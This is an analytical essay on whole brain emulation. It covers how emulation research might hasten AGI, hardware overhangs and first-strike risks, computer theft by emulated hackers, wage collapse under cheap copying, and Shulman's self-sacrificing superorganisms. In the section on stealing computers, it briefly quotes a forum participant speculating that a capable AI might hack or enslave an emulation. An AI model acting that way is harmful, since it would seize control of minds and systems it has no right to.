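Critics of emulation research reply that an emulation project would map the cortex along with everything else, and that its methods would make partial emulations easier for other people to build. They also doubt that studying human drives would solve the hardest part of the problem, which is making values that survive while a mind grows more intelligent and changes itself. Some of them would accept almost no risk of hastening AGI, because they think a long delay is possible and that current efforts to make AGI safe have little chance of success. People on Byrnes's side are more willing to take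 a small risk, because they doubt that anyone can delay AGI indefinitely.

Byrnes has the better argument about mapping alone. The critics admit that connectomics by itself may not contribute much to AI, and their strongest points are about projects that aim for a complete working human emulation. A map limited to the steering regions would be safer still. But the benefits may come too late. Even supporters expect a basic human connectome only in about 2040 or 2050, so it would help with the motives of the first AGI only if AGI arrived much later than most forecasters now expect.

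### How much sooner would AGI arrive?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo written with the help of the AI model Claude, attempts to quantify the harm. It estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The memo also finds that funding emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective, so the low estimate is not part of a case for funding the field.

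The calculation is simple. Suppose AGI is *T* years away and neuroscience is responsible for a fraction *f* of progress in AI. Over the whole period, neuroscience then saves about *f* × *T* years. If the world spends *S* dollars a year on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, the extra money is a share of $100 million ÷ (*S* × *T*) of the total. Multiplying the two gives the time saved, and *T* cancels out:

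years saved = *f* × ($100 million ÷ *S*)

A longer wait for AGI gives neuroscience more time to help, but it also makes $100 million a smaller part of everything spent. The memo gives three versions:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress due to neuroscience | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AGI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

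The 3 per cent figure is based partly on history. Of 20 major advances in machine learning, the memo finds that neuroscience contributed directly to two: the original neural network, in 1958, and convolutional networks for recognising images, in 1989. Five others have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the remaining 13, including the transformer design behind modern language models, have none. Spending also suggests a low figure. AI research costs $100 billion to $200 billion a year, and the relevant neuroscience costs $2 billion to $4 billion. If neuroscience were much more useful to AI than its share of spending suggests, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding more of it.

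The high version assumes a 20 per cent chance per decade of a breakthrough, in which neuroscience supplies a missing idea and saves five years of work. That averages one year saved per decade, or 10 per cent.

The figures for spending on relevant neuroscience are inconsistent. The second row of the table uses $1 billion to $2 billion a year, half the figure in the comparison with AI spending. Using the larger figure throughout would roughly halve the answer.

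A bigger problem is that the formula treats money for emulation like any other money for neuroscience, and estimates its future influence on AI largely from the past influence of neuroscience. Critics say that neuroscience has given AI so little because nobody has come close to emulating a brain. The central estimate is equivalent to about a 1 in 2,400 chance that the $100 million saves AI developers five years. Somebody who thought the chance was 1 in 100 would get an expected saving of 18 days instead. The history of machine learning can't settle which is right, because no AI company has ever had a working emulation of a mouse brain to borrow ideas from.

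It still seems reasonable to estimate that the next $100 million would bring AGI forward by a day or so, because most of that money would go to research on small animals, and more to how their brains are wired than to how they learn. The estimate is much less reliable for later spending. Multiplying it by a hundred suggests that $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks, but a project of that size might produce the partial emulations that critics fear.

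### When the danger ends

Emulation research can't hasten AGI once AGI exists, and the possible harm shrinks as AGI gets closer. If AGI is two years away, no discovery about the brain can bring it forward by five. Schons's optimistic schedule puts an emulated mouse in the 2030s, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. If both are roughly right, an emulated mouse cortex will come too late to be useful to AI companies.

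AGI might arrive later than that, but AI developers would probably still have less and less to learn from the brain as AI gained abilities by other means. The main exception would be if current methods stalled. Byrnes has argued that brain-inspired approaches may be the most plausible route to AGI, and if he is right, the cortex's learning rules could remain valuable for many years.

The danger would also persist under a long ban on advanced AI. Governments might be able to stop companies from training enormous models, but they would find it much harder to police a few theorists with modest computers. Those theorists would keep getting new ideas from emulation research, which would make the ban harder to maintain. Yet such a ban is also the most likely way for emulation to come first. Governments that chose this route would need to restrict research on how the cortex learns as well as large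 AI models, even though no emulation of the engineer could work for long without that research.

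## Could the arrival of emulations set off a conflict?

Whoever runs the first human emulations may gain an enormous workforce within days, and rivals might attack to prevent this. An attack is most likely if computers can already run huge numbers of copies when the last obstacle to emulation disappears, and if those computers are easy to steal. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) makes the main argument for this view and closely links the risks of emulation to computer security. Peter Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

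### Which obstacle falls last

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* cites Bostrom's point that how much warning people get depends on the order in which scanning, modelling and computing power become good enough.

Suppose sufficient computing power is the last technology that emulation needs. Laboratories will already have emulated mice and perhaps monkeys, and everyone can see that a human will follow once chips are cheap enough. The first emulated engineer is very expensive to run and may think more slowly than the original did. Governments have years to respond before a second or a thousandth copy becomes affordable.

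Suppose the last missing piece is the rules of plasticity, and companies have meanwhile filled data centres with fast chips for other purposes. When somebody gets the model right, those data centres can run a million copies of the engineer. Such a hardware overhang, meaning computing power that already exists when a technology first works, could turn a laboratory result into a shift of power within weeks.

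Eckersley and Sandberg therefore thought that emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. This argument depends on computers continuing to improve. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley acknowledged that Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing, might end before neuroscience was ready. Waiting would then add nothing to the overhang. A delay would also give governments time to negotiate treaties and write laws, so hurrying makes sense only if computers improve faster than institutions do, as they clearly have in recent decades.

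Second, the paper suggests that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because emulations of more people could then start at once. If technicians had scanned 10,000 people by the time anyone could run the scans, and there were room for a million emulations, the first population could be 100 copies of each person. If neuroscientists understood brains first, the first population might instead be a million copies of the first person scanned, all with her loyalties and any dangerous traits.

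Eckersley and Sandberg were right to put less weight on this prediction. A sudden arrival is most likely if the scans are ready and the missing knowledge comes last, so the greater variety of people would come with less warning. Cost is also a problem for the idea. If the first human connectome costs $100 billion, as Schons estimates, nobody will have 10,000 of them in storage.

### Sandberg's model of 2014

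In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate when emulation might arrive and which obstacle would be overcome last. His program generated 100,000 possible futures by choosing random values for the unknown quantities.

In each future, the program first picks how much detail an emulation needs. The most likely choice is a detailed model of the electrical behaviour of neurons, but it can be coarser or finer. This determines *C*, the computing power needed to run one brain at normal speed. The program then picks a budget *B* between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve *M*(*t*) for the computing power that a dollar buys in year *t*. It fits the curve to historical data and makes it level off eventually. The hardware is ready when

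*M*(*t*) × *B* = *C*

In Sandberg's model, serious work on scanning and interpreting brains begins at a random date within 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years on average, with a standard deviation of ten. Sandberg gave the date for neuroscience a standard deviation of 30 years because he considered it the hardest part to estimate. Emulation arrives when all three are ready.

Half of the successful runs reached emulation before 2064, and only 2.4 per cent did so before 2040. Sandberg also tried an older computing dataset and a version in which computing power grows exponentially without levelling off.

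| | Main version | Older data | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if emulation comes | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware comes last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Neuroscience comes last | 35% | 51% | Seldom |
| Scanning comes last | 8% | 17% | Seldom |
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% | Never |

The fitted exponential puts emulation 51 years later than the other curve because it follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Both curves are reasonable, and the choice between them also largely determines which obstacle comes last. Sandberg warned that the model in many ways just combines his own guesses.

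One of those guesses now looks too hopeful. Sandberg's model caps a project's spending on computers but not on scanning. By the estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 16,000 microscopes for a one-year scan would alone cost more than the largest budget in the model. The chance that scanning comes last therefore seems much higher than 8 per cent. Sandberg expected that if scanning came last, a few brains would serve as templates for many emulations.

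Such a large project would be hard to hide, which is somewhat reassuring. Rivals would know years ahead that somebody was trying to emulate a human, although they might not know how close the attempt was to working.

### How many emulations could run at once?

Sandberg measured the hardware overhang with a quantity he called overshoot: the number of emulations that $1 million can run when the technology arrives. He chose a million dollars because emulations at about that price would start to compete with human workers. For a project with any other budget,

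number of emulations = overshoot × (budget ÷ $1 million)

A billion-dollar project can therefore run 1,000 emulations if the overshoot is 1, and a million if the overshoot is 1,000. With the larger overshoot, it might instead run 1,000 emulated engineers at 1,000 times human speed, if the computers could divide up the work well enough. Each engineer would then experience a year in under nine hours.

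When hardware is the last technology to arrive, the overshoot can't exceed 1. By definition, the project can only just afford a single emulation, so if it has a billion dollars, a million dollars buys a thousandth of one. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, that limit doesn't apply. At least half of Sandberg's results had an overshoot below 1,000, but the top quarter started at several billion and the top tenth at 10^16.

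An overshoot of three billion would let the billion-dollar project run three trillion emulated engineers, several hundred for every person alive. The most extreme results come from scenarios where the brain is simpler than expected and the breakthrough happens after decades of progress in chips. Sandberg did not know how seriously to take these results, and it seems best to treat them as a sign that the model has no good upper bound.

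A rough calculation puts today's overshoot far below 1. If the work divided perfectly, Feng's simplified human-scale model would need 120 times as many processors to run at normal speed, or about 1.7 million. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, the processors for a single emulation would cost $17 billion, which gives an overshoot of about 0.00006. Computing would have to become 17,000 times cheaper to raise the overshoot to 1. That is about 14 doublings, or 28 years if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years.

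Better software could shorten this considerably, and more realistic neuron models could lengthen it. But the calculation supports Eckersley and Sandberg's view of timing. If researchers completed the engineer's model tomorrow, only a few governments and companies could afford to run even one copy of her, whereas a model completed in the 2060s might spread immediately. AGI could shorten the interval by improving chips and brain models together.

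The need for electricity could also slow the spread of emulations. In most of Sandberg's runs, an emulation used far more power than a living brain, and in some it needed more than the world generated in 2010. But when breakthroughs in neuroscience came late, each emulation used very little power because chips had become so efficient by then.

### Why a rival might strike first

Suppose one country has just emulated the engineer and can run a million copies of her, while a hostile country has no emulations. Today, money turns into power slowly, because a billionaire who wants to build an organisation has to recruit people, manage them and keep them working towards the same end. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Eckersley thinks emulations would be different because an emulation with 1,000 times the resources could make 1,000 times as many copies of itself and immediately have 1,000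 times the capacity. The copies would share a goal, so they would need less management.

A hostile country may do better to attack now if it expects to fall far behind soon. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, and its losses from fighting would equal 20 per cent of what is at stake. If it waits a year, it will be so far behind that it can expect to keep only 10 per cent. Attacking immediately is worth 50 − 20 = 30 per cent, which is better than 10. If its rival's lead grew slowly enough that it could still expect to keep 45 per cent after a year, it would do better to wait and try to catch up.

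The numbers are invented, but they show why a sudden lead is more dangerous than a large one built over decades. The leader could prevent the war by offering its rival 40 per cent, which both would prefer to fighting. But the rival has to believe the leader will still honour the offer next year, when a million engineers have made the leader much stronger. A promise would be easier to believe if the leader handed over something it could not take back, such as the emulation technology.

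The leader also has reasons to strike, since it knows that its rival is tempted to attack and may prefer to fight at a time of its own choosing. Eckersley thought that groups of emulations might fear one another in this way, and that their attacks could escalate unexpectedly. Even defensive steps might look threatening. If the leader made 100,000 copies of a security expert to protect its networks, the rival could not tell whether the copies were preparing to break into its own networks.

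Emulations' high speed would make all this harder to manage. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulated general staff could do nearly three years of planning during one day of negotiations. To keep up, human leaders would have to let their emulations negotiate or decide for them. Groups of copies willing to be deleted for a common cause might be even more dangerous.

However, even if a million emulated engineers quickly designed a missile shield, somebody would still have to build the factories, find the materials and test the result. In the meantime, a rival with nuclear weapons could still deter an invasion. This delay would make the shift of power more gradual and reduce the temptation to strike first. It would not apply to work done entirely on computers, and the most worrying example of such work is breaking into other computers.

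### When computers are worth stealing

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing power. If computing power were easy to steal, they thought the arrival of emulations would be more likely to destabilise relations between states.

Criminals already hijack computers, but they gain fairly little. With emulations, they could use a stolen data centre to run a workforce that steals more data centres. Suppose a thief runs 1,000 copies of a skilled hacker, and each copy captures enough computing power in a week to run one more. The group doubles every week and passes a million after ten weeks. If defenders recapture machines as fast as the hackers take them, the group does not grow. A fairly small change in the balance between attack and defence could therefore determine whether the thefts are a nuisance or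 a catastrophe.

Theft would also make a first strike more rewarding. An attacker that takes over a data centre can delete the emulations there and run its own on the same machines, whereas bombing a factory destroys it for both sides. If two countries have a million emulations each and one captures a quarter of the other's computers, it will have 1.25 million emulations against 750,000.

Eckersley and Sandberg's paper includes a scenario titled "The Attacker Always Wins". If attackers always won in computer security, no country could rely on its emulations surviving an attack, and each would have to strike first. A treaty would not help much, because a single cheat could take everything. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a science-fiction forum discussion of the paper, one participant adds that a capable AI might find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulation.

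Several things make such an extreme world unlikely. Owners can keep backups on machines with no network connection, so a deleted emulated engineer could be restored. Data centre owners can also cut the power and physically retake the buildings. Early emulations would be particularly hard to run on stolen computers, because a human-scale model needs thousands of processors that constantly exchange data. A million hijacked laptops in separate homes would be nearly useless for this. Stolen computers would be much easier to use once an emulation could fit on a single machine, which is another reason to prefer that emulations arrive early.

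A thief might also want to steal the emulated engineer herself. The raw images of her brain would be too bulky to smuggle out, because copying one zettabyte at 100 gigabits a second would take about 2,500 years. But the finished model would be far smaller, and a rival who stole it would skip the most expensive part of the project. The theft might prevent a war by closing the gap between the two countries, or start one if the leading country found out.

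### Can defenders keep up?

In 2014, Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to some arguments that the computers running emulations could be kept secure. Later evidence is mixed. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) draws on computing theory and experience from security operations to conclude that any modern software in use always contains more undiscovered flaws, which good engineering can reduce but never eliminate. The paper recommends distributing fixes quickly and designing systems that can withstand a successful attack.

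In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley himself said that truly secure systems would need hardware rebuilt from the ground up. An ordinary chip leaks information through its timing, power use and radio emissions. Computers also contain many smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody has rigorously re-engineered to resist modern attacks. He was talking about the hardware that future AI would run on, but emulations would probably run on the same kind. His view is compatible with the 2014 paper's optimism if insecurity is avoidable in principle and the industry hasn't paid to avoid it.

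AI can now find software flaws for attackers to exploit or for owners to repair. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, suggests that the outcome depends largely on how fast organisations can install repairs. If AI can write reliable fixes and test them on a replica of the system, defenders gain the advantage. If it can't, attackers can exploit a flaw between its discovery and its repair. Software vendors usually control when fixes come out, so a customer whose AI finds a flaw may not be free to repair it.

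But property rights can survive imperfect security. Burglars can get into most houses, yet people still own their furniture, because burglary is risky and the profits are small. The same might hold for computing power as long as theft is unprofitable. However, emulations would make a stolen data centre far more valuable, so security that is good enough today could become inadequate as soon as the first emulation works.

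The engineer's copies would all share the same vulnerabilities. Eckersley noted that when everybody uses the same well-protected system, it may be very hard to break into, but one successful attack compromises everyone. He considered it an open question whether variety is safer. A million copies of one engineer would be an extreme case of uniformity. A thief who stole one copy could try lies and threats on her, restarting her after every failure, until one worked, and then use it on all the others.

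It seems unsafe to assume that owners of ordinary computers could stop a large group of emulated hackers. A few heavily guarded data centres, with purpose-built hardware and no outside connections, would have a much better chance. Since only large data centres could run the first emulations, securing them this way might be enough protection for the early years.

### Should the research be open?

Eckersley and Sandberg thought that openness would make emulation safer if computers can be secured, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They leaned towards the first possibility, and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

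When emulation methods are public, several countries can emulate people at about the same time, so none gains a sudden lead for the others to fear. They can also follow one another's progress, whereas rivals of a secret project may assume the worst. But if computing power is easy to steal and the software is public, any thief can run emulated workers on stolen machines. Keeping the software secret at least limits the number of groups that can exploit a theft.

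If the microscopes make a scan cost billions of dollars, a small country could not afford its own emulations even with free software, so publishing the methods might do little to close the gap between the richest countries and the rest. Sharing the finished scans would close it, but would also let anybody run the scanned people for any purpose. A compromise would be to publish the methods and software, keep each person's scan private, and let rival countries send volunteers to a jointly owned scanning centre. Each country would then have emulations of people it trusted, so it would not need to steal another country's.

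Before AGI, openness also has a drawback unrelated to war, because AI developers could use what emulation researchers publish. After AGI, the choice between openness and secrecy depends mainly on whether the computers are secure.

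## What would cheap copying of workers do to an economy?

Even if nobody fights over the first emulations, they could ruin people who depend on wages. If a company can copy a skilled emulated worker for almost nothing, competition should push her pay down to the price of the computers she runs on. This is called Malthusian competition, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when a population can grow faster than output. Discussing Hanson's *The Age of Em* on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan says the theory has been wrong about biological humans for centuries but would apply to minds that people can copy like software.

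### Why wages would fall

Suppose an emulated engineer earns $100 an hour and costs $10 an hour to run, including hardware and electricity. Whoever starts another copy gains $90 an hour, so people make more copies. The new engineers compete for the same contracts, which pushes the hourly rate down. Copying stays profitable until the rate falls to about $10. If the copying also drives up the rent on computers, wages and running costs will meet somewhere above $10 until factories make enough computers to bring the rent back down.

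Hanson argued in 1994 that emulations' own choices about copying would drive down wages. He imagines an uploaded lawyer who does not care whether she has copies, but agrees to one if its life would be worth living. She need not give the copy any money, because a lender can pay for its hardware and collect the debt from its wages. She therefore keeps agreeing until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. By then there are more lawyers than before, a large fraction of them her copies, and many other lawyers have lost their jobs.

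In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson described what the wage for each type of job would have to cover. In symbols,

wage = *h* + *T* ÷ *n* + *m*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware, *T* is the cost of training one emulation for the job, *n* is the number of copies that share the training, and *m* is the extra amount needed to get two productive emulations to compete. If training the engineer costs $2 million and 1,000 copies of her each work 10,000 hours, the training adds only 20 cents an hour to her wage.

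If workers could be copied cheaply, talent would stop being scarce. Companies now hire fewer lawyers and more janitors than they would if both cost the same. Econlib quotes a passage from Hanson's book in which emulated lawyers cost little more than emulated janitors, so companies hire more lawyers.

### When the result holds

The law has to allow copying, and lenders have to be able to collect their debts. Factories must also be able to make computers quickly, or the owners of existing computers will take most of the gains. Hanson thinks that strong global coordination could keep wages up by restricting copies, but this would require surveillance that would be hard to manage.

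For wages to fall close to hardware costs, there must also be competition. If one company owned the only emulated engineer, it could run fewer copies and charge more, as software companies do now. A second company with an equally good engineer would usually push prices down, unless the two agreed to keep them high. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that once technicians have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of hardware costs.

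A thousand scans may be too expensive. At Schons's figure of $100 billion each, they would cost $100 trillion, nearly a year's output of the world economy. Later scans would surely be cheaper, but for some years the owners of a few scanned people might find it easy to collude.

Hanson expects most people to refuse to work for bare running costs, but their refusal would make little difference, because one capable person who accepts could be copied enough times to fill a whole profession. Her copies would share her attitude, so the population would soon consist largely of people who value life even when it is hard. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, because they are the most likely to repay. Hanson expects emulations to give up whatever doesn't make them more productive in the long run, but not to become as poor as possible, because a lineage that copies itself recklessly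 loses money and eventually shrinks.

This part of the argument is convincing. Human values have limited population growth only because children take decades to raise and often reject their parents' values. Neither would be true of copies, which would start work at once with the same values as the original.

### Wage earners and owners

Human workers would be worse off than emulations at the same wage, because humans need more than electricity to live. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) warns that emulations could drive wages for most jobs below what a human needs to survive. Jobs that need a body would last longer, and Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers.

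People who own land, company shares or computers would do well, since cheap labour makes these assets more productive. According to the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, humans can no longer earn wages and their share of the world's wealth falls, but their total wealth rises fast. In another Econlib piece (2016), Caplan finds this very comforting, arguing that emulations would dominate humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

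The comparison is reassuring only to people who own shares. Hanson wrote that most wealth consists of people's ability to work, which emulations would make worthless. He suggested that workers could trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. But they would have to do so early, because nobody will pay much for an engineer's future wages once the first emulated engineer is running.

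Governments could instead tax emulations and give the money to those who lose their wages. Hanson preferred this to a ban. The tax could be low, because if output grew a hundredfold, 1 per cent of it would equal everything the world produces today. It would also be an odd tax, because each copy would be poorer than the people receiving the money. Hanson noted that political systems have often failed to make such bargains even when everybody could gain.

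He compares humans in this future to retirees, whom workers today rarely rob or kill. But today's workers expect to need the same protection when they retire, whereas an emulation will never become a biological human. The owners would stay comfortable only if emulations, or whoever controls them, kept respecting property they could take.

Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines. Such growth would leave displaced workers very little time to find other support. But that rate looks much too fast for the early years. Very large data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so construction would have to become dozens of times faster before the economy could grow that quickly.

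### What a copied worker would cost

AI-assisted estimates from 2026 put the cost of running an emulated engineer at about $40,000 an hour, so nobody could run one for $10 an hour today. Most of the cost is for memory, because an emulation has to keep track of some 170 trillion synapses, which takes between 1 and 3.5 petabytes. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of them. The $40,000 estimate uses a central figure of 20,000 chips, each rented for $2 an hour.

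This is far below the 1.7 million processors that Feng's model would need to run at normal speed, because it assumes much better software, which would update a synapse only when a signal arrives instead of 10,000 times a second. Without that improvement, an emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips. The central figure also assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a realistic brain model.

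The engineer also could not run very fast. All 20,000 chips have to finish each step, which covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain time, before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds per step, and calculating the neurons takes about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, less than that calculation alone takes. No arrangement of these chips could reach the 1,000 times human speed that Hanson expects.

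An hour of the emulated engineer's work costs $40,000 at human speed and $8,000 at five times human speed. A human expert who charges $200 an hour is 40 to 200 times cheaper. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could run about 75 copies of the engineer.

Costs will fall, however. Epoch AI calculates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, which halves the cost of a given amount of computing every 1.7 years. If that continued and emulations benefited fully, their work would become competitive in stages:

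| Human wage to match | Halvings needed | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 an hour | 5.3 to 7.6 | 9 to 13 |
| $20 an hour | 8.6 to 11 | 15 to 19 |
| $1 an hour | 13 to 15.3 | 22 to 26 |

The trend is uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the halving time is 1.4 to 2.3 years, so the wait for the cost to fall to the expert's wage could be anywhere from 7 to 18 years. Its figures also measure peak calculating speed, whereas an emulation mostly needs memory, which has recently become more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading for four to five times what they were a year earlier. The rent on an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an even higher figure for October, $2.74. At that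 rent, the engineer costs about $55,000 an hour, which adds roughly nine months to each wait. But a computer designed for emulations, with more memory for each processor, might cost much less than a hall of H100s.

The effect on wages therefore depends heavily on when emulation arrives. If it arrived in 2048, in line with Schons's optimistic schedule, and chips kept improving at the present rate, an hour of the engineer's work would cost only $1 to $5, and nearly everyone's wages would come under downward pressure as soon as companies had copies of her. If AGI made emulation possible by 2033, the same hour would still cost about $460 to $2,300. Few employers would pay that, and they could use AGI instead.

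### If AGI does the work for less

Hanson expected the era of emulations to end once other AI reached human level at a competitive cost. He wrote in *The Age of Em* that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived. If AGI comes first, the era of emulations may never begin.

Cheaper chips won't help emulations catch up, because AGI runs on the same chips. A leading AI model now needs perhaps 8 to 16 of them, so the 20,000 chips that run one emulated engineer could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. Even if future models needed 100 chips each, the same 20,000 could run 200 copies. AI developers can also make any change that lowers the price of running their models, and the price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen five- to tenfold a year. Emulation developers have less freedom, because an emulation has to stay faithful to a brain that evolved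 to run a body on very little energy.

Researchers might be able to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The brain's mental work may need only about a thousandth of the computation that a detailed simulation performs. But a network that correctly predicts what the engineer will do in the next few seconds may not change over ten years the way she would. And an employer who only wants bridges designed has no reason to prefer the network to AGI.

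AGI could make emulated workers unprofitable to run while human workers still find jobs. Suppose AGI can do an hour of engineering on ten chips, which rent for $20. A human engineer can still find work at up to $20 an hour, even if AGI is better than she is at everything, because nobody can use her brain to run AGI. An emulated engineer running at five times human speed produces $100 worth of work in an hour, but the chips she occupies could be rented out for $40,000 for other work, so nobody would run her for her labour.

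So if AGI is much cheaper than emulation, the population of emulated workers does not explode as Hanson describes. Demand for them would come mainly from people who want a particular person emulated, such as her relatives or the person herself. At present costs, she would need about $350 million a year to keep running at normal speed. Laws that reserved certain jobs for humans might also create some demand, if they counted emulations as human.

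The threat to human wages remains, because it never depended on emulation. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson argues that machines at first take over only a few jobs and make people more productive at the rest, so wages rise. Once machines can do most jobs, they replace more labour than they assist, and wages can fall along with the price of computers. Restrepo (2025) similarly concludes in *We Won't be Missed* that after AGI, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and human labour's share of national income approaches zero.

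Pay need not be low even if workers' share of income shrinks. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, average wages are higher after AGI than before it. In his model, output grows in proportion to computing power, so additional chips always remain useful, and so does a person who can do the work of some of them.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is gloomier. It uses a standard formula for output, *Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital, *A* is the level of technology, and *a* and *b* add up to at most 1. In a competitive market the wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is *a* × *Y* ÷ *L*. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and AGI increases the supply of labour a thousandfold while capital and technology stay the same. Wages fall to about 6 per cent of their old level.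 If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages don't fall when *a* + *b* = 1, but they halve if limited land or minerals reduce *a* + *b* to 0.9.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anything besides computing power and skill stays scarce, and whether better technology can make up for the scarcity. Land and energy seem likely to stay scarce for a long time, so Epoch AI's argument seems closer to right for the distant future. Wages could still rise for years before then.

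### Copies that accept deletion

Emulated workers would matter much more in a world without AGI, perhaps because governments had banned it. Shulman argues that competition in such a world would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He describes three advantages this willingness would give them.

A superorganism can always work at its best. Human performance varies greatly with tiredness, boredom and distraction. The owners of an emulated engineer can save her state at nine in the morning on a very good day, start a copy from that state whenever a short task comes in, and delete the copy when the task is done. For a longer job, they can let one copy read the background material, save that copy, and start each part of the job from the new saved state. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on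 tasks that take less than an hour.

The group can also experiment on its members. It might teach a million copies of the engineer by different methods, then delete the others and replace them with copies of the one who learned most. It could also test changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs or surgery. Most changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a rare success would carry over to every later copy. A gain of 2 per cent per round would double productivity after 35 rounds, so Shulman expects experiments to matter more eventually than working at peak performance.

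Finally, members can trust one another. Testers can put copies of a saved engineer through staged temptations until they know her loyalties well. Experience might later change a copy's values, but members agree to be deleted before this can happen. When the group develops a better engineer, it can also limit how many copies it makes of her and sell her work at a high price, whereas self-interested copies would multiply until the profit was gone.

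Not many people need to find this acceptable. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Somebody who thinks she survives might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might hate the idea of dying but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

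Malthusian competition would make even a modest advantage decisive. Suppose ordinary emulations earn $10 an hour and spend all of it renting hardware. A superorganism that gets twice as much work from the same computers can afford to pay up to $20. If it bids the rent up to $15, ordinary emulations can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. A country could outlaw such groups, but Shulman thinks it would fall behind countries that allowed them, and might have to repeal the law or submit to them.

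His military example has two hostile powers. Either could completely destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That threat would deter self-interested individuals, because each would face a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the loss as a larger version of its daily deletions and copy the survivors as soon as it had new hardware.

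The contrast between a superorganism and self-interested emulations is weaker than it looks, because self-interested emulations can keep backups too, and a person with a safe backup might lose only her last few days. Retaliation would also destroy data centres and power stations, which a superorganism needs for whatever it wants to achieve. *The Age of Em* says that emulations in general need not fear death but would fear the destruction of war. Growing back from 10 per cent takes 3.3 doublings, which is about ten weeks if the economy doubles every three weeks, but nearly seven years if it doubles every two years. A superorganism might still attack if it valued permanent control of the world far more than a few lost years. Most individuals would not, because they could enjoy only a little of what they gained, so Shulman's example does identify a real danger.

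### Loyalty or contracts?

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that short-lived copies would be useful. In *The Age of Em*, they do most of the work and cut costs by a factor of two or three. But he thinks property, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains without shared devotion. Before a copy is made, the engineer agrees that it will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. This would favour people who keep such agreements peacefully, but that requires much less than total loyalty to a group.

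Hanson also thinks keeping copies' values the same would make them less productive. Shulman's argument works best if a mind's values are like a small file that the group can copy into every member. In a real brain, values may be mixed up with everything else. If so, a copy who spends a year working on bridges will also come to want different things from one who spends it on engines. The group can prevent this by restarting everybody from a single version, but then it loses what they learned, since nobody knows how to merge two minds. A generalist may also be worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson adds that evolution has already adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

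He thinks species and companies follow a similar pattern. Values are shared much more closely within one brain or small team than within a nation. He therefore expects groups of emulations to be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but sees no reason for them to grow until one group includes everyone.

The disagreement depends mainly on whether an outsider can enforce the group's agreements. This seems easy in ordinary business, because a copy who changes her mind about deletion can do little if the owner of the data centre can switch her off. The group doesn't need her loyalty to save money on her work, so Hanson is probably right that superorganisms would have no overwhelming advantage in designing bridges. But his view is less reassuring than it sounds, because the owner can just as easily switch off copies who beg to continue.

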